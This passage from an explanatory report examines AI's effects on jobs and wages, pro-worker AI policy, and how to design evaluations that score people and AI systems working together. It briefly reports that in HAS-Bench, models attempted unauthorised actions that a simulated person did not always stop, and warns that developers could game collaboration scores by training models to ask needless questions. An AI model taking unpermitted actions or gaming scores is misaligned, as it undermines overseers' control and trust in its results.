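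The first comparison should be feasible because Mercor's map shows 715 occupations with no covered tasks, though researchers would have to match occupations carefully. The API data offer a hint of market demand. According to Anthropic, the shares of requests for automated sales outreach and for automated trading each at least doubled between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither use is programming, where benchmarks cluster. But customers set up these uses with a general-purpose model, so the growth doesn't show what Anthropic was trying to build.

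Programming is probably the worst field for separating the causes. It has the most benchmarks and many paying customers, and AI companies need it themselves, so any of the three could explain a finding that developers concentrate on programming agents.

Researchers could learn more from the release of a new benchmark if they also knew when customers started asking for the skill it tests. If large contracts for that skill came before both the benchmark and the training tasks, customer demand would be a likelier cause than the benchmark. A rise in one industry's labour costs would be harder to use as evidence, because leading developers sell the same model to many industries and might not notice the change. Smaller companies that make AI for a single industry should respond more visibly.

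Academic research already provides some evidence on the last row. If Wang, Yang and colleagues are right that research on coding agents is too focused on autonomy, customers can't be the whole reason, because many academics have none. The cause could be benchmarks, the ideal of AGI, or the hope of a job at an AI company. Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by checking whether academics change what they build when a prestigious team evaluation becomes available. Academics who were following benchmarks should move toward it, while it should have little effect on those committed to AGI.

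### Policies that would work without new benchmarks

Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine directions for US policy to encourage pro-worker AI, but don't estimate how much each would achieve. The last column of the table is an assessment of whether each could work if AI companies and researchers kept their current benchmarks.

| Proposal | Whom it mainly affects | Could it work with today's benchmarks? |
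|---|---|---|
| Use public spending on health care and education to favour AI that supports staff | Buyers | Partly |
| Build AI expertise in government | Public buyers and regulators | Yes, as support for other policies |
| Fund research on AI that works well with people | Researchers | Partly |
| Hold competitions for publicly funded AI | Developers | No |
| Tax labour, equipment and software more equally | Buyers | Yes |
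| Enforce competition law against dominant AI companies | Developers | Yes |
| Give workers more say over AI | Employers and developers | Yes |
| Protect workers' and creators' rights over the expertise used to train AI | Developers | Yes |
| Loosen licensing rules so that more people can do expert tasks with AI | Workers and employers | Yes |

The tax proposal acts most directly on the market. In the example above, equal tax rates would make the worker cheaper than the software again, regardless of the software's benchmark scores. Competition policy would work more slowly, by giving start-ups a better chance to succeed without fitting into a dominant company's business.

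Giving workers rights over their expertise could make both automation and assistants more expensive to build, if developers had to pay for the work they train on. The electricians' assistant that Acemoglu and colleagues praise, for example, depends on problems that experienced electricians have documented. Licensing reform would widen the market for tools that help nurses or paralegals do more, but the doctors and lawyers who do that work now would be somewhat worse off.

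Acemoglu and colleagues have in mind competitions like those run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The effect of such a competition would depend on how the organisers choose the winner. If judges scored each AI working alone, the competition would be one more solo benchmark, paid for with public money. Research grants have a milder form of the same problem, since a researcher who designs AI to work with people still has to measure whether it does.

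Public spending may be the most powerful of the nine. US government insurance programmes paid $2.1 trillion for health care in 2023, or 43% of the national total. Payments and penalties under a 2009 law helped raise the share of hospitals with electronic health records from about 10% to nearly 100% in less than a decade. But it is easier to check whether a hospital has electronic records than whether its AI makes nurses better at their jobs, and a public buyer would have to measure that improvement to pay for it.

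## Are tools that assist better for workers than tools that replace?

Even if a public buyer could prove that an AI tool made nurses better at their jobs, nurses might not be better off. A hospital might pay them more because they could do more, or it might hire cheaper staff who could do the same work with the tool. Critics of solo benchmarks assume that workers do better when AI assists them than when it replaces them. Economists disagree about this, and some doubt that the distinction is useful.

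### How automation changes the demand for labour

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a set of tasks that either people or machines can do. Making a shirt, for example, involves designing it, weaving the cloth, keeping the accounts and selling the result. In their model, new technology can affect the demand for labour in three main ways:

- **Displacement:** machines take over tasks that people used to do.
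- **Productivity:** production gets cheaper and output grows, so firms need more people for the tasks that remain.
- **Reinstatement:** technology creates new tasks that people do better than machines.

An industry's total wages equal its value added (sales minus the materials and services it buys) multiplied by labour's share of that value. In the simplest version of the model, labour's share equals the share of tasks that people do. Suppose people do 60% of the tasks in an industry with a value added of $100 million, and machines then take over some of those tasks.

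| Situation | Value added | Labour's share | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | $100 million | 60% | $60 million |
| Automation with a small gain in productivity | $110 million | 50% | $55 million |
| Automation with a large gain in productivity | $130 million | 50% | $65 million |
| Small gain, followed by new tasks for people | $110 million | 60% | $66 million |

Automation always lowers labour's share of income in this model, but total wages can still rise if productivity rises enough. Workers fare worst when a machine is only slightly better than the cheap labour it replaces, because it displaces people without making the industry much more productive.

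More than six in ten US workers in 2018 were in specialties that did not exist in 1940, according to research that Acemoglu and colleagues cite. But after 1980 most new work was in professional, technical and managerial jobs, which often required more education than displaced clerks and factory workers had. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that in the three decades before their study, automation displaced more labour and new tasks created less work than in earlier decades. They infer both effects from changes in labour's share within industries, so the estimate depends on their model.

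### Wages and bargaining power

Brynjolfsson argues that when a machine can do a worker's task, the worker's contribution becomes less valuable and more of the income goes to the machine's owner. An employer still needs the worker if the machine instead extends what the worker can do, and will pay much more for someone with a bulldozer than for someone with a shovel.

His argument about power depends on who controls knowledge. An employer can't own what an experienced worker knows, so the worker can demand higher pay and a say in decisions. Once that knowledge is in software, a company can own, copy and sell it. A government could still redistribute the gains, but people whose work nobody needed would have little power to stop it from reversing that policy.

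Some historical evidence supports the argument. Acemoglu and colleagues report that British weavers' earnings fell by two thirds in the early 19th century, after factories replaced their skills with machines and cheap labour. Brynjolfsson notes that median wages have risen more than tenfold since 1820, and he credits this mainly to augmentation. But the same two centuries included a great deal of automation, so the rise shows only that other forces outweighed any harm automation did to wages.

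Brynjolfsson also uses "augmentation" broadly, to include technologies that let people make entirely new things. A tool that only speeds up existing work may raise wages much less.

### Five kinds of technology

Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish five kinds of technology by how each affects the value of expertise, meaning the specific knowledge a task requires.

| Kind | Example | Effect on the value of expertise | Good for workers? |
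|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Could rise or fall | Unclear |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster electric cable stripper | Could rise or fall | Unclear |
| Automating | A robot installs the cables | Falls | No |
| Expertise-levelling | A fingertip sensor lets a technician measure blood oxygen without a blood test | Rises for some workers, may fall for others | Unclear |
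| Task-creating | Fibre-optic networks need specialists to plan and maintain them | Rises | Yes |

Expertise is well paid only if it is useful and scarce. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but the controllers earn about three and a half times as much. Almost anyone can learn to be a crossing guard in a few days, while a controller needs years of training.

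The economists illustrate the differences with three imaginary AI tools for aircraft mechanics, who earn a median of $79,000 a year in the US. The first, the Automator, watches through cameras and tells an untrained person what to do at each step. The second, the Assistant, suggests tests and repairs to a trained mechanic, handles the paperwork and provides practice cases. The third, Liftoff, trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft and supports them on the job.

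The Automator would reduce mechanics' pay even if airlines hired more of them, because the job would no longer require scarce knowledge. The Assistant would help mechanics do harder work, but it would also help beginners compete with experienced staff. The economists consider only the third tool, Liftoff, clearly good for workers. It prepares people for new work that the economists assume almost nobody does yet, so the newcomers would undercut few existing workers.

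### A high team score can go with lower pay

The Automator needs a person to do the physical work, so it would probably do very well in a team evaluation. Suppose evaluators gave 100 repairs to trainees and 100 to certified mechanics, with these results:

| Tool | Repairs trainees got right | Repairs mechanics got right | Mechanics' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 85 | 65 |
| Automator | 90 | 92 | 2 |
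| Assistant | 40 | 97 | 57 |

The average uplift is 38.5 repairs with the Automator and 16 with the Assistant. Neither AI can complete a repair alone, so the synergy equals the uplift. A leaderboard based on either measure would rank the Automator first, even though that tool would leave airlines little reason to pay for a certified mechanic unless the law required one.

These numbers are invented, but real experiments have also found levelling, as Merali's did among translators. An employer might respond by paying beginners more or experts less, and the experiment can't show which.

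If AI narrows the performance gap between workers in an experiment, that effect may also not last over a career. In an interview about young workers, David Autor, one of the three economists, warned them to "beware of the illusion of competence". *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Autor's view that AI can widen differences in skill.

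### The same tool in different markets

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI* that AI's effect on labour depends on the economy and cannot be a property of the technology. Fertiliser, for example, makes farm workers more productive without automating their tasks. But people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper, so farms need fewer workers.

Cash machines automated part of bank tellers' work, but they also increased demand for bank branches, which helped teller employment. Teller jobs fell later, when the iPhone made mobile banking possible and people needed fewer branches, although nobody had designed the phone to imitate a teller.

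The elasticity of demand measures how strongly purchases respond to price. If it is ε, halving the price multiplies the quantity sold by 2^ε. Suppose labour is the only cost, the price falls in line with it, and a free tool halves the labour needed for each unit. Employment is then multiplied by ½ × 2^ε, or 2^(ε − 1). An industry that started with 1,000 workers would end up with these numbers:

| Elasticity of demand | Quantity sold | Workers | Change in employment |
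|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as much | 707 | −29% |
| 1 | Twice as much | 1,000 | None |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times as much | 1,414 | +41% |

The result is the same whether the tool automates half the tasks or doubles each worker's speed. An evaluator who knows exactly how a tool works, but nothing about its market, can't predict whether employment will rise or fall.

The price of the tool matters too. If using it costs 20% of the original cost of each unit, the total cost per unit falls by only 30%. With an elasticity of 1.5, employment then falls by 15% instead of rising by 41%. An assisting tool at the same price would have the same effect.

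This example is a strong objection to treating augmentation as shorthand for "good for employment". But it covers only the number of workers, and a tool's design can still affect what they earn. If a tool automates the half of a job that requires expertise, employers can fill the rest with lower-paid staff, whereas automating the routine half leaves more specialised work, for which pay may rise. The Automator and the Assistant would therefore affect pay differently, even in the same market for aircraft repair.

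Acemoglu and colleagues accept that most technologies have unclear effects, so Tadepalli's examples mainly challenge their claim that task-creating technology is different. The iPhone created new work for app developers but took work from bank tellers. A technology can therefore help workers who do the new tasks and harm workers in a business it makes less necessary. Liftoff avoids this problem only because the economists assume it has almost no incumbents to harm.

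Tadepalli also asks how a government could identify the right tools in advance. One of the economists' examples is software that helps US patent examiners find earlier inventions. They acknowledge that its effect depends on whether the patent office uses the time saved to hire fewer examiners. A judge awarding a prize for the software couldn't know what the office would do. Tadepalli finds policies such as equal taxes on labour and software more coherent, but considers them ways to share the gains from AI rather than to create a different kind of AI.

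### Whether expertise should stay scarce

In a 2026 newsletter post, the economist Joshua Gans objects to defining pro-worker technology as technology that makes expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, and a tool that gives more people an ability makes that ability less scarce, so Gans sees the two parts of the definition as contradictory.

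He compares expertise-levelling technology with education. People who could read and write did very well when few others could, and they lost that advantage when schools taught everyone. Hardly anyone would call universal education bad for workers, but by the economists' standard its effect would be unclear.

The comparison shows that protecting the value of existing expertise can't be the only aim, since that would sometimes keep other people out of good jobs. But people who have learned to read can take that skill to any employer, while people who can do a job only with a particular AI tool depend on its owner, who can raise the price or withdraw the tool. Brynjolfsson's concern about bargaining power applies to them even if they earn more than before.

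Gans also argues that nobody can reliably predict what a technology will do to workers. An AI tool for teachers might help them give each pupil more suitable work, or it might allow less qualified people to teach. He thinks economists should instead start by looking for something that markets fail to price, as they did with pollution.

### When automating one person's task helps another

In *The Turing Transformation* (2023), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb question whether building AI to match human performance must hurt workers. In their model, a job has two tasks, one that needs a rare skill and one that almost anyone can do. Without AI, firms hire only the specialists, who do both. If AI automates the skilled task, many more people can do the job.

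Suppose 100 specialists earn $100 a day, while 200 other people earn $60 a day elsewhere. AI then supplies the specialists' rare skill, so all 300 can do the job, and competition sets the pay at $90. The specialists lose $10 each and the others gain $30, so total pay rises from $22,000 to $27,000 a day. If there were no other workers to benefit, the same pay cut would lower the total from $10,000 to $9,000.

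The gain also depends on how much the AI's owner charges. If the owner charged enough to push pay down to $65, the newcomers would still take the job, but total pay would be only $19,500. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that owners with enough market power could leave even the expected winners no better off.

Their clearest example is taxi driving. London taxi drivers typically study for three or four years to memorise the city's streets, a skill that navigation apps automated. Apps such as Uber then let almost anyone with a car compete. The US had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times as many people drove for Uber, though these counts don't measure drivers' hours or earnings.

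Acemoglu and colleagues also discuss ride-hailing, and they largely agree that existing drivers faced lower wages while a much larger number of newcomers got work. They still don't call the technology pro-worker, because it made drivers' expertise less valuable. The disagreement is partly about whose interests count most, a question that better data could not settle.

Agrawal and colleagues also give computers and the internet as examples in the other direction. These technologies look more like augmentation than automation because they let people do things they could not do before, but they helped highly educated workers most and contributed to the decline of middle-wage jobs. Which workers a technology helps may therefore matter more for inequality than whether it was designed to assist or replace people.

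### What has happened to employment

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known evidence on AI and jobs. It uses US payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, and divides occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks AI could affect. The latest version, from August 2026, finds no widespread job losses. But between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more.

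Brynjolfsson and colleagues then used the Anthropic Economic Index's classification of Claude conversations to separate automating from augmenting uses. The table shows how employment changed in occupations with one standard deviation more of either kind of use (a typical difference between occupations), holding the other kind and overall use constant.

| Age | More automating use | More augmenting use |
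|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8% | +1.6% |
| 26–30 | −3.6% | +1.0% |
| 41–49 | −0.8% | +2.4% |
| 50 and over | −0.6% | +1.5% |

The declines for workers under 30 and the gains for those over 40 are statistically significant, though the gain for the oldest group is only narrowly so. The other figures could be due to chance. The researchers found a similar pattern with newer Claude data. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues (2025) also found falling demand for labour in occupations prone to automation and rising demand in those prone to augmentation.

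These results fit the view that augmentation is better for workers, but they don't show that it helps young people. For example, a firm may not hire a junior programmer because AI helps its senior programmer finish more work.

The classification also describes how people use Claude, which may differ from how employers use AI. Occupations with a lot of automating use may have had other troubles as well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, and the paper reports several reasons for caution:

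- **Education.** Young workers' employment fell by 18 percentage points in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed. The gap shrinks to 9 points after an adjustment for the share of college graduates in each occupation. Education could be a separate cause, or AI could be replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach.
- **Earlier trends.** Frank, Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, argue that the trouble began too early for ChatGPT to have started it. In the payroll data, exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic and then lost ground. By late 2022 they were back to about their earlier position, and they have since fallen well below it.
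- **Other data.** For 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in a national survey, which could be chance. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, and differ most on education, health and public administration.

Some critics blamed the fall in entry-level hiring on the rise in interest rates in 2022. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the payroll researchers replied that interest rates don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell so disproportionately. Adjusting for interest rates leaves the 18-point estimate almost unchanged.

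Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the main US household survey and found no jump in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even when they counted people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. This is compatible with the decline in exposed jobs if graduates who would have entered those jobs found other work, but the harm to young workers would then be smaller than the decline suggests.

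Evidence from France is also mixed. In *Generative AI*, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026) report that since late 2022, firms' permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others. But fewer permanent contracts are ending, and total employment does not differ significantly between firms that use AI heavily and other firms.

There is less evidence about wages, which are central to Brynjolfsson's argument. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed jobs. Their data leave out bonuses and shares, and employers may be slow to change salaries. Freelancers' incomes can change faster. A study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Another study cited in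 the report found that demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%.

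## How to build an evaluation that scores the human-AI team

An evaluation can measure how much a person and an AI system achieve together, and how much of the person's time the work takes. It cannot predict what an AI tool will do to wages, because wages also depend on the market. The evaluation's designer has to choose the task, the people, the interface, the scoring rule and the budgets, and each choice can change which AI system scores highest.

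### The task, the people and the interface

A designer can either write new tasks or adapt a solo benchmark so that people can take part. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that adapting a benchmark is easier, while new tasks can be closer to real work. An adapted benchmark also comes with solo scores for many models. But solo benchmark makers usually try to put everything the AI needs into the written task, which leaves less for a person to add.

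A better test of teamwork would include some vague requests and some facts that only the person knows. But a designer can overdo this. If only the person has the password to a database, the AI is bound to fail alone, and the team will look good by comparison however badly the two work together. The safest way to avoid this is to take a random sample of real jobs before checking which ones AI can do.

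For CentaurEval, Luo and colleagues chose tasks that AI models rarely solve on their own. They kept a template only if a standard model solved at most 5% of 20 trial versions and several other leading models each solved at most 10% of another ten. This is a good way to find work that needs a person, but it can't show how common such work is.

Choosing participants matters as much as choosing tasks. If each developer brings its own participants to a competition, the winner may have just recruited the best ones, so the organisers should assign people to AI systems at random. Participants also differ in how well they use AI, which Kulveit and colleagues consider a particularly important source of confusion in team results. They suggest that researchers start by finding a way to measure it. Results for beginners and experts should appear separately, because a tool that lets beginners match experts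 may affect pay very differently from one that helps both.

The interface determines what the person and the AI can see and do. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish four kinds of collaboration and suggest different measurements for each.

| Kind of collaboration | Example | What to measure besides the result |
|---|---|---|
| Working together in real time | Programming as a pair | Whether the two take turns smoothly |
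| Working with delays | The AI drafts a document and the person edits it later | How easily the person can revise the draft |
| Advice | The AI recommends and the person decides | Whether the person overrules the AI at the right times |
| Supervision | The AI decides and the person watches | How many errors the person catches, and whether their attention lasts |

The same model can improve people's work or make it worse, depending on how they use it. Kulveit and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and Chan (2024) in which people used a language model for creative work. Non-experts came closer to experts' quality when the model commented on their drafts, but experts' work got worse when the model did most of the writing. An evaluation that tested only one of these uses would have given a poor idea of what the model could do for people.

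### The scoring rule and the budgets

The score should depend mainly on the finished work, judged by hidden tests or by graders who don't know who produced it. If the evaluation also gave points for good collaboration, such as one for each clarifying question, developers could raise their scores by training models to ask questions nobody needs. Records of questions and corrections are more useful for explaining a result than for scoring it.

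To compare teams fairly, an evaluator also has to count what they used. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab borrows an economist's production function for this:

Y = f(K, L)

The result is Y = f(K, L), where K is the AI's computing budget and L is the number of minutes of human time. The lab measures K in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The person working alone produces f(0, L), and the AI working alone produces f(K, 0). The uplift is f(K, L) − f(0, L), and the person's contribution is f(K, L) − f(K, 0). Synergy is the smaller of these two differences.

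The lab also recommends reporting the value of one more minute of human time, which economists write as ∂f/∂L. Suppose two models fix the following shares of software problems, with the same computing budget but different amounts of help from a programmer:

| Minutes of the programmer's time | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% |
| 10 | 62% | 58% |
| 30 | 70% | 76% |
| 60 | 73% | 80% |

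With Model A, each of the first ten minutes adds 1.2 percentage points, each of the next twenty adds 0.4, and each of the last thirty adds 0.1. Suppose a company gains $200 from each problem solved and pays the programmer $1 a minute. Ignoring computing costs, its average profit per problem is highest with Model A when it buys ten minutes, at $114 (0.62 × $200 − $10), and with Model B when it buys 30 minutes, at $122.

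Model B is therefore the better purchase, although Model A would top both a solo leaderboard and a team leaderboard that allowed only ten minutes of human time. A designer who chooses a single time limit may unintentionally decide which model wins, so the evaluation should report results for several limits.

The same applies to computing. METR (2026) argues that a score at one level of spending is unsatisfactory if results keep improving as spending rises, and suggests reporting how much results improve with extra spending. This matters in team evaluations because people can prompt an AI to do more work. In CentaurEval, programmers with Copilot used an average of 2.2 million tokens per task, compared with 0.5 million for Copilot alone.

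Giving the AI several attempts at each task helps check whether the teams did better only because they used more computing. In Luo and colleagues' study, at least one of Copilot's ten attempts succeeded on 3.11% of tasks. Programmers with Copilot passed 31.11%, so more computing alone can't explain their advantage.

Evaluators also need to count human time carefully. Someone who starts an agent and then answers email for an hour has not spent that hour on the task. Participants in METR's second programming trial found this kind of time hard to report, so evaluators should record screen activity instead of relying on participants' estimates.

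### A worked design with four groups

Kulveit and colleagues outline a first team evaluation based on real issues from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. An issue is typically a bug report or a request for a new feature. The evaluation compares four conditions:

- a person working alone
- an AI working alone
- a person and an AI working together in real time
- a person and an AI working together with delays, for example when the AI writes a fix and the person reviews it later

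Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many issues each group resolves, how good the code is, and how long the work takes. They would also record whether people are right to accept or overrule the AI's suggestions. Participants would solve other problems without AI before and after the session, to show whether they had learned anything.

Each issue should appear in all four conditions, but with different people, since a programmer who has already fixed a bug knows the answer. The issues should also be newer than the AI's training data, which might otherwise contain the fix.

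The number of sessions depends on how small a difference the evaluators want to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the success rates in two groups, each group needs about this many independent sessions:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices, a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of finding one that does. If people succeed 60% of the time alone and 70% with AI, the formula gives about 353 sessions per group. With two-hour sessions at $60 an hour, the three groups that include people cost 3 × 353 × 2 × $60, or about $127,000.

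| Success rates to tell apart | Sessions per group | Cost of the three groups with people |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | 78 | $28,000 |
| 60% and 70% | 353 | $127,000 |
| 60% and 65% | 1,468 | $528,000 |

These figures cover only participants' pay. Experienced programmers may also want more than $60 an hour. At the $150 METR originally paid, the middle row would cost about $318,000.

The AI-only group is far cheaper. If each attempt used $5 of computing, 353 attempts would cost $1,765. Simpler tasks, like those in WorkBench, can cost well under a dollar each. A developer can afford an AI-only test every time it changes a model, but would hesitate to spend $127,000 each time.

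Showing that the team beats the AI alone may cost much more than showing that it beats the person alone. Suppose the AI solves 68% of the issues and the team solves 70%. Even if the evaluators already knew the AI's success rate exactly, they would need more than 4,000 team sessions to detect the difference, costing about half a million dollars. With 353 sessions, they could show that the team beats the person, but not whether it beats the AI. Giving partial credit for nearly correct work might reduce the number of sessions needed, because it records more information than a pass or fail.

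*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends that such trials describe in detail how AI changes people's behaviour, rather than aim for statistical precision or test for a single yes-or-no answer. The recommendation came after volunteers tried out the study's procedures and ran into problems. This approach suits a regulator who wants to understand a risk, but a leaderboard needs reliable numbers to rank AI systems. A designer could do both by watching a dozen people closely and fixing the interface before paying for hundreds of sessions.

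### What researchers have built so far

The Stanford project was still preparing its own evaluations in November 2026, but other researchers have built tests that cover parts of the design. Luo and colleagues' CentaurEval comes closest, because it measures the person, the AI and the team. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used jobs from Upwork, the freelance marketplace where the researchers work. *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) varied how much a simulated person took part. *KOLAB* (Hayati, Setiani and colleagues, 2026) recorded professionals using AI for their own work.

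| Evaluation | Size | Who plays the person | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| CentaurEval | 45 participants and 45 task templates | Real computing students and recent graduates | How common such tasks are in real work |
| UpBench | 322 freelance jobs | Real expert freelancers, who only review the work | Whether feedback helps more than a second attempt without it |
| HAS-Bench | 397 tasks | An AI model, GPT-4.1 | How real people would do |
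| Kolab | 100 sessions with 50 participants | Real professionals from 40 occupations | How the person or the AI would do alone |

CentaurEval shows how an evaluation can detect the effect of AI assistance with few participants, by testing each person both with and without it. Each participant did two tasks with Copilot and two without, in random order, over two sessions a day apart. Of the 90 attempts in each condition, 28 succeeded with Copilot and 17 without. The 95% confidence intervals for the two success rates overlap (22.5% to 41.3% with Copilot, 12.1% to 28.2% without), but when Luo and colleagues compared each person's results across the two conditions, the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.007).

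Copilot seemed to help most with the hardest tasks, where successes rose from 2 to 7 out of 30, compared with a rise from 11 to 13 on the easiest tasks. These counts are too small to establish a difference. Just over half of the participants also reported adopting a fundamentally different approach that the AI had suggested, so they weren't using it only to type faster.

UpBench has an AI do a complete job, such as a translation or a financial plan. An expert freelancer marks the result against 5 to 20 criteria and explains what is wrong, and the AI tries again. One round of feedback raised the share of jobs completed from 39.8% to 51.2% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 19.6% to 33.5% for GPT-5. The jobs were simple and well defined, and the agents had no web access, so Yi and colleagues warn against applying the results to more capable agents.

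HAS-Bench pairs a model with a simulated person who can answer questions, comment on drafts, and approve or block actions. Wu, Huang and colleagues tested five models, all now old. On average, the models completed 8.4 percentage points more of the tasks with the simulated person as an equal partner than they did alone. GPT-4.1 gained 16.9 points, but the small model Llama-3.1-8B gained nothing, apparently because it couldn't use the help.

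More involvement wasn't always better. In coding and research tasks, Wu, Huang and colleagues also tried having the simulated person volunteer information at a fixed point. GPT-4.1 then solved 27 tasks that it had failed in the equal partnership, but failed 13 that it had solved before. The researchers attributed these failures to information that was too early, redundant or distracting. The kind of involvement mattered too. When a task included an action that needed permission, a simulated person who could only comment on drafts prevented unauthorised actions in 54% of cases, while one who could only approve or block actions prevented them in every case.

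Kolab is the most realistic of the four. The professionals brought problems from their own jobs, mostly used Claude, and recorded their screens for a total of 115 hours. Hayati and colleagues traced what happened to 692 pieces of AI output. People used 66% of them unchanged, modified 19% and rejected 15%, though legal professionals modified 41%.

People often revise AI output outside the chat window. An architect, for example, asked Claude for a floor plan, then rebuilt the walls in design software, keeping the parts they liked. A transcript of the chat would not have shown which parts the architect kept. To learn whether AI output is useful, an evaluator therefore has to check what ends up in the final product.

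### How the results can mislead

UpBench doesn't separate the effect of human feedback from the effect of a second attempt. An AI that fails a job may succeed the next time without any advice, and Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test this. Claude Sonnet 4 completed about 37 more jobs after feedback. If it would have completed 20 of those just by trying again, the feedback accounts for only 17, a gain of about 5 percentage points instead of 11.

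This would also change what the feedback is worth. Yi and colleagues calculate the job value at which a more expensive method pays for itself by dividing the extra cost by the extra chance of success. If a review costs $10 and raises the chance of success by 11.5 percentage points, it pays for itself on jobs worth more than about $87. If it adds only 5.3 points beyond a free second attempt, the job has to be worth more than about $190. A fair test would give another group of agents a second attempt, with the same computing budget and an instruction to check their work, but no feedback.

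The reviewers in UpBench also used the marking guide when they wrote their feedback, so they could tell the AI exactly where it had lost marks. Ordinary clients may be less sure what they want. A better design would keep the guide from the reviewers and have other people do the final grading. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You* points out that all the reviewers were top-rated freelancers, so the results show what excellent feedback can do. It also reports that runs took 14.5 minutes with human guidance and 3.6 without it.

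A test can also exaggerate a person's value by withholding information from the AI. In one HAS-Bench task, a passenger wants the cheapest economy flight. When the AI works alone, it is never told this and keeps the original business-class booking. When it works with a simulated passenger, it asks and books the right seat. This shows that asking helps, but not that the passenger has any skill the AI lacks. Evaluators can separate the benefit of the person's information from the benefit of their skill by adding a group in which the AI works alone with a complete brief, as RealCLI does.

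### Simulated people

Simulated users make a team evaluation almost as cheap as a solo test and let evaluators repeat the same session. But developers could end up building AI that works well with other AI rather than with people, a risk that also applies to CentaurBench and RealCLI.

Results can depend heavily on the personality that the designer gives the simulated person. Wu, Huang and colleagues tested three personalities for each kind of task, keeping the AI and the tasks the same. Success rates differed between the best and worst personality by 22 percentage points in coding, 33 in research and 63 in bargaining, but by less than 7 in customer service for shops, airlines and phone companies. A leaderboard for bargaining could therefore reflect the designer's choice of personality more than the quality of the AI.

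Kolab provides indirect evidence that today's models don't understand professionals well enough to stand in for them. Hayati and colleagues showed AI models recordings of professionals working with an AI and asked them to predict what the professional would do with the AI's output. Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted that people would use the output unchanged in 71% of the cases where they in fact rejected it. The models also predicted how satisfied people were with the collaboration, on a scale of one to five. None had a smaller average error than always guessing five.

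Predicting a particular person's reaction from a video and playing a believable user are different tasks, so a model could be bad at one and adequate at the other. But a simulated user with the same bias as Gemini would accept work that a professional would throw away. Kulveit and colleagues add that simulated users probably show too little of people's tiredness, emotions, biases and variety. They recommend using simulated users for quick early tests, not as a replacement for people.

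An evaluator could check a simulation by having real people do a random sample of the tasks with several AI systems. If the systems rank similarly with real and simulated users, the simulation may be good enough for choosing which versions to test further. The evaluator would need to repeat the check, because a developer that trained its model with a simulated user could gradually fit the model to that simulation's behavior.

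### Differences between people, and changes over time

Large differences in skill can hide the effect of the AI. Suppose each programmer does six sessions, and lasting differences between programmers account for 20% of the variation in success. If each person works only with the AI or only without it, their six results partly repeat the same information, and the evaluators need about 706 sessions per group instead of 353. If everyone does half their sessions with the AI and half without it, the differences between programmers cancel out and about 282 sessions per group are enough. This assumes the AI helps everyone by about the same amount. The drawback of having everyone work both ways is that people may carry over what they learned from the AI to the sessions without it.

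People who will work without AI may be hard to find, as METR discovered with programmers. *Cyborg evals* suggests comparing people who use a current AI with people who use the next one. This would help a developer find out whether its new model is a better assistant than the old one. It can't show how much AI helps overall, because nobody in the comparison works without it. The developer should also test the new model alone, in case it now does better without a person.

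On some tasks, probably including some of CentaurEval's, the AI's solo score will catch up with the team's, so that another minute of human time adds nothing. Evaluators can watch for this by running each new model alone on the same tasks. They should publish those results even when people no longer help, rather than just replacing the tasks with ones that AI still fails. Otherwise the evaluation would always show that people are needed, whatever happened in the workplace.

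A team can also do well while its human member learns little. Suppose two groups of trainees take a test without AI, work for a month, and take a similar test. The group that worked with AI improves from 50% to 54%, and the group that worked without it from 50% to 62%. Testing only the AI users would show a small gain, but not that they improved 8 points less than the other group. Single sessions, like those in CentaurEval, are too short to detect this. An evaluator who worries about dependence should also test experienced workers, who have skills to lose.

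Another problem with long trials is that companies often update their AI products. If a model changes halfway through, the early and late participants have used different assistants. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners for *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, about trials that measure how AI changes people's performance. The remedies they collected include standard libraries of tasks and testing software with recorded versions. A shared library would make trials by different researchers easier to compare. Version records would let researchers see which participants an update had affected, but keeping an old model available requires the developer's cooperation.

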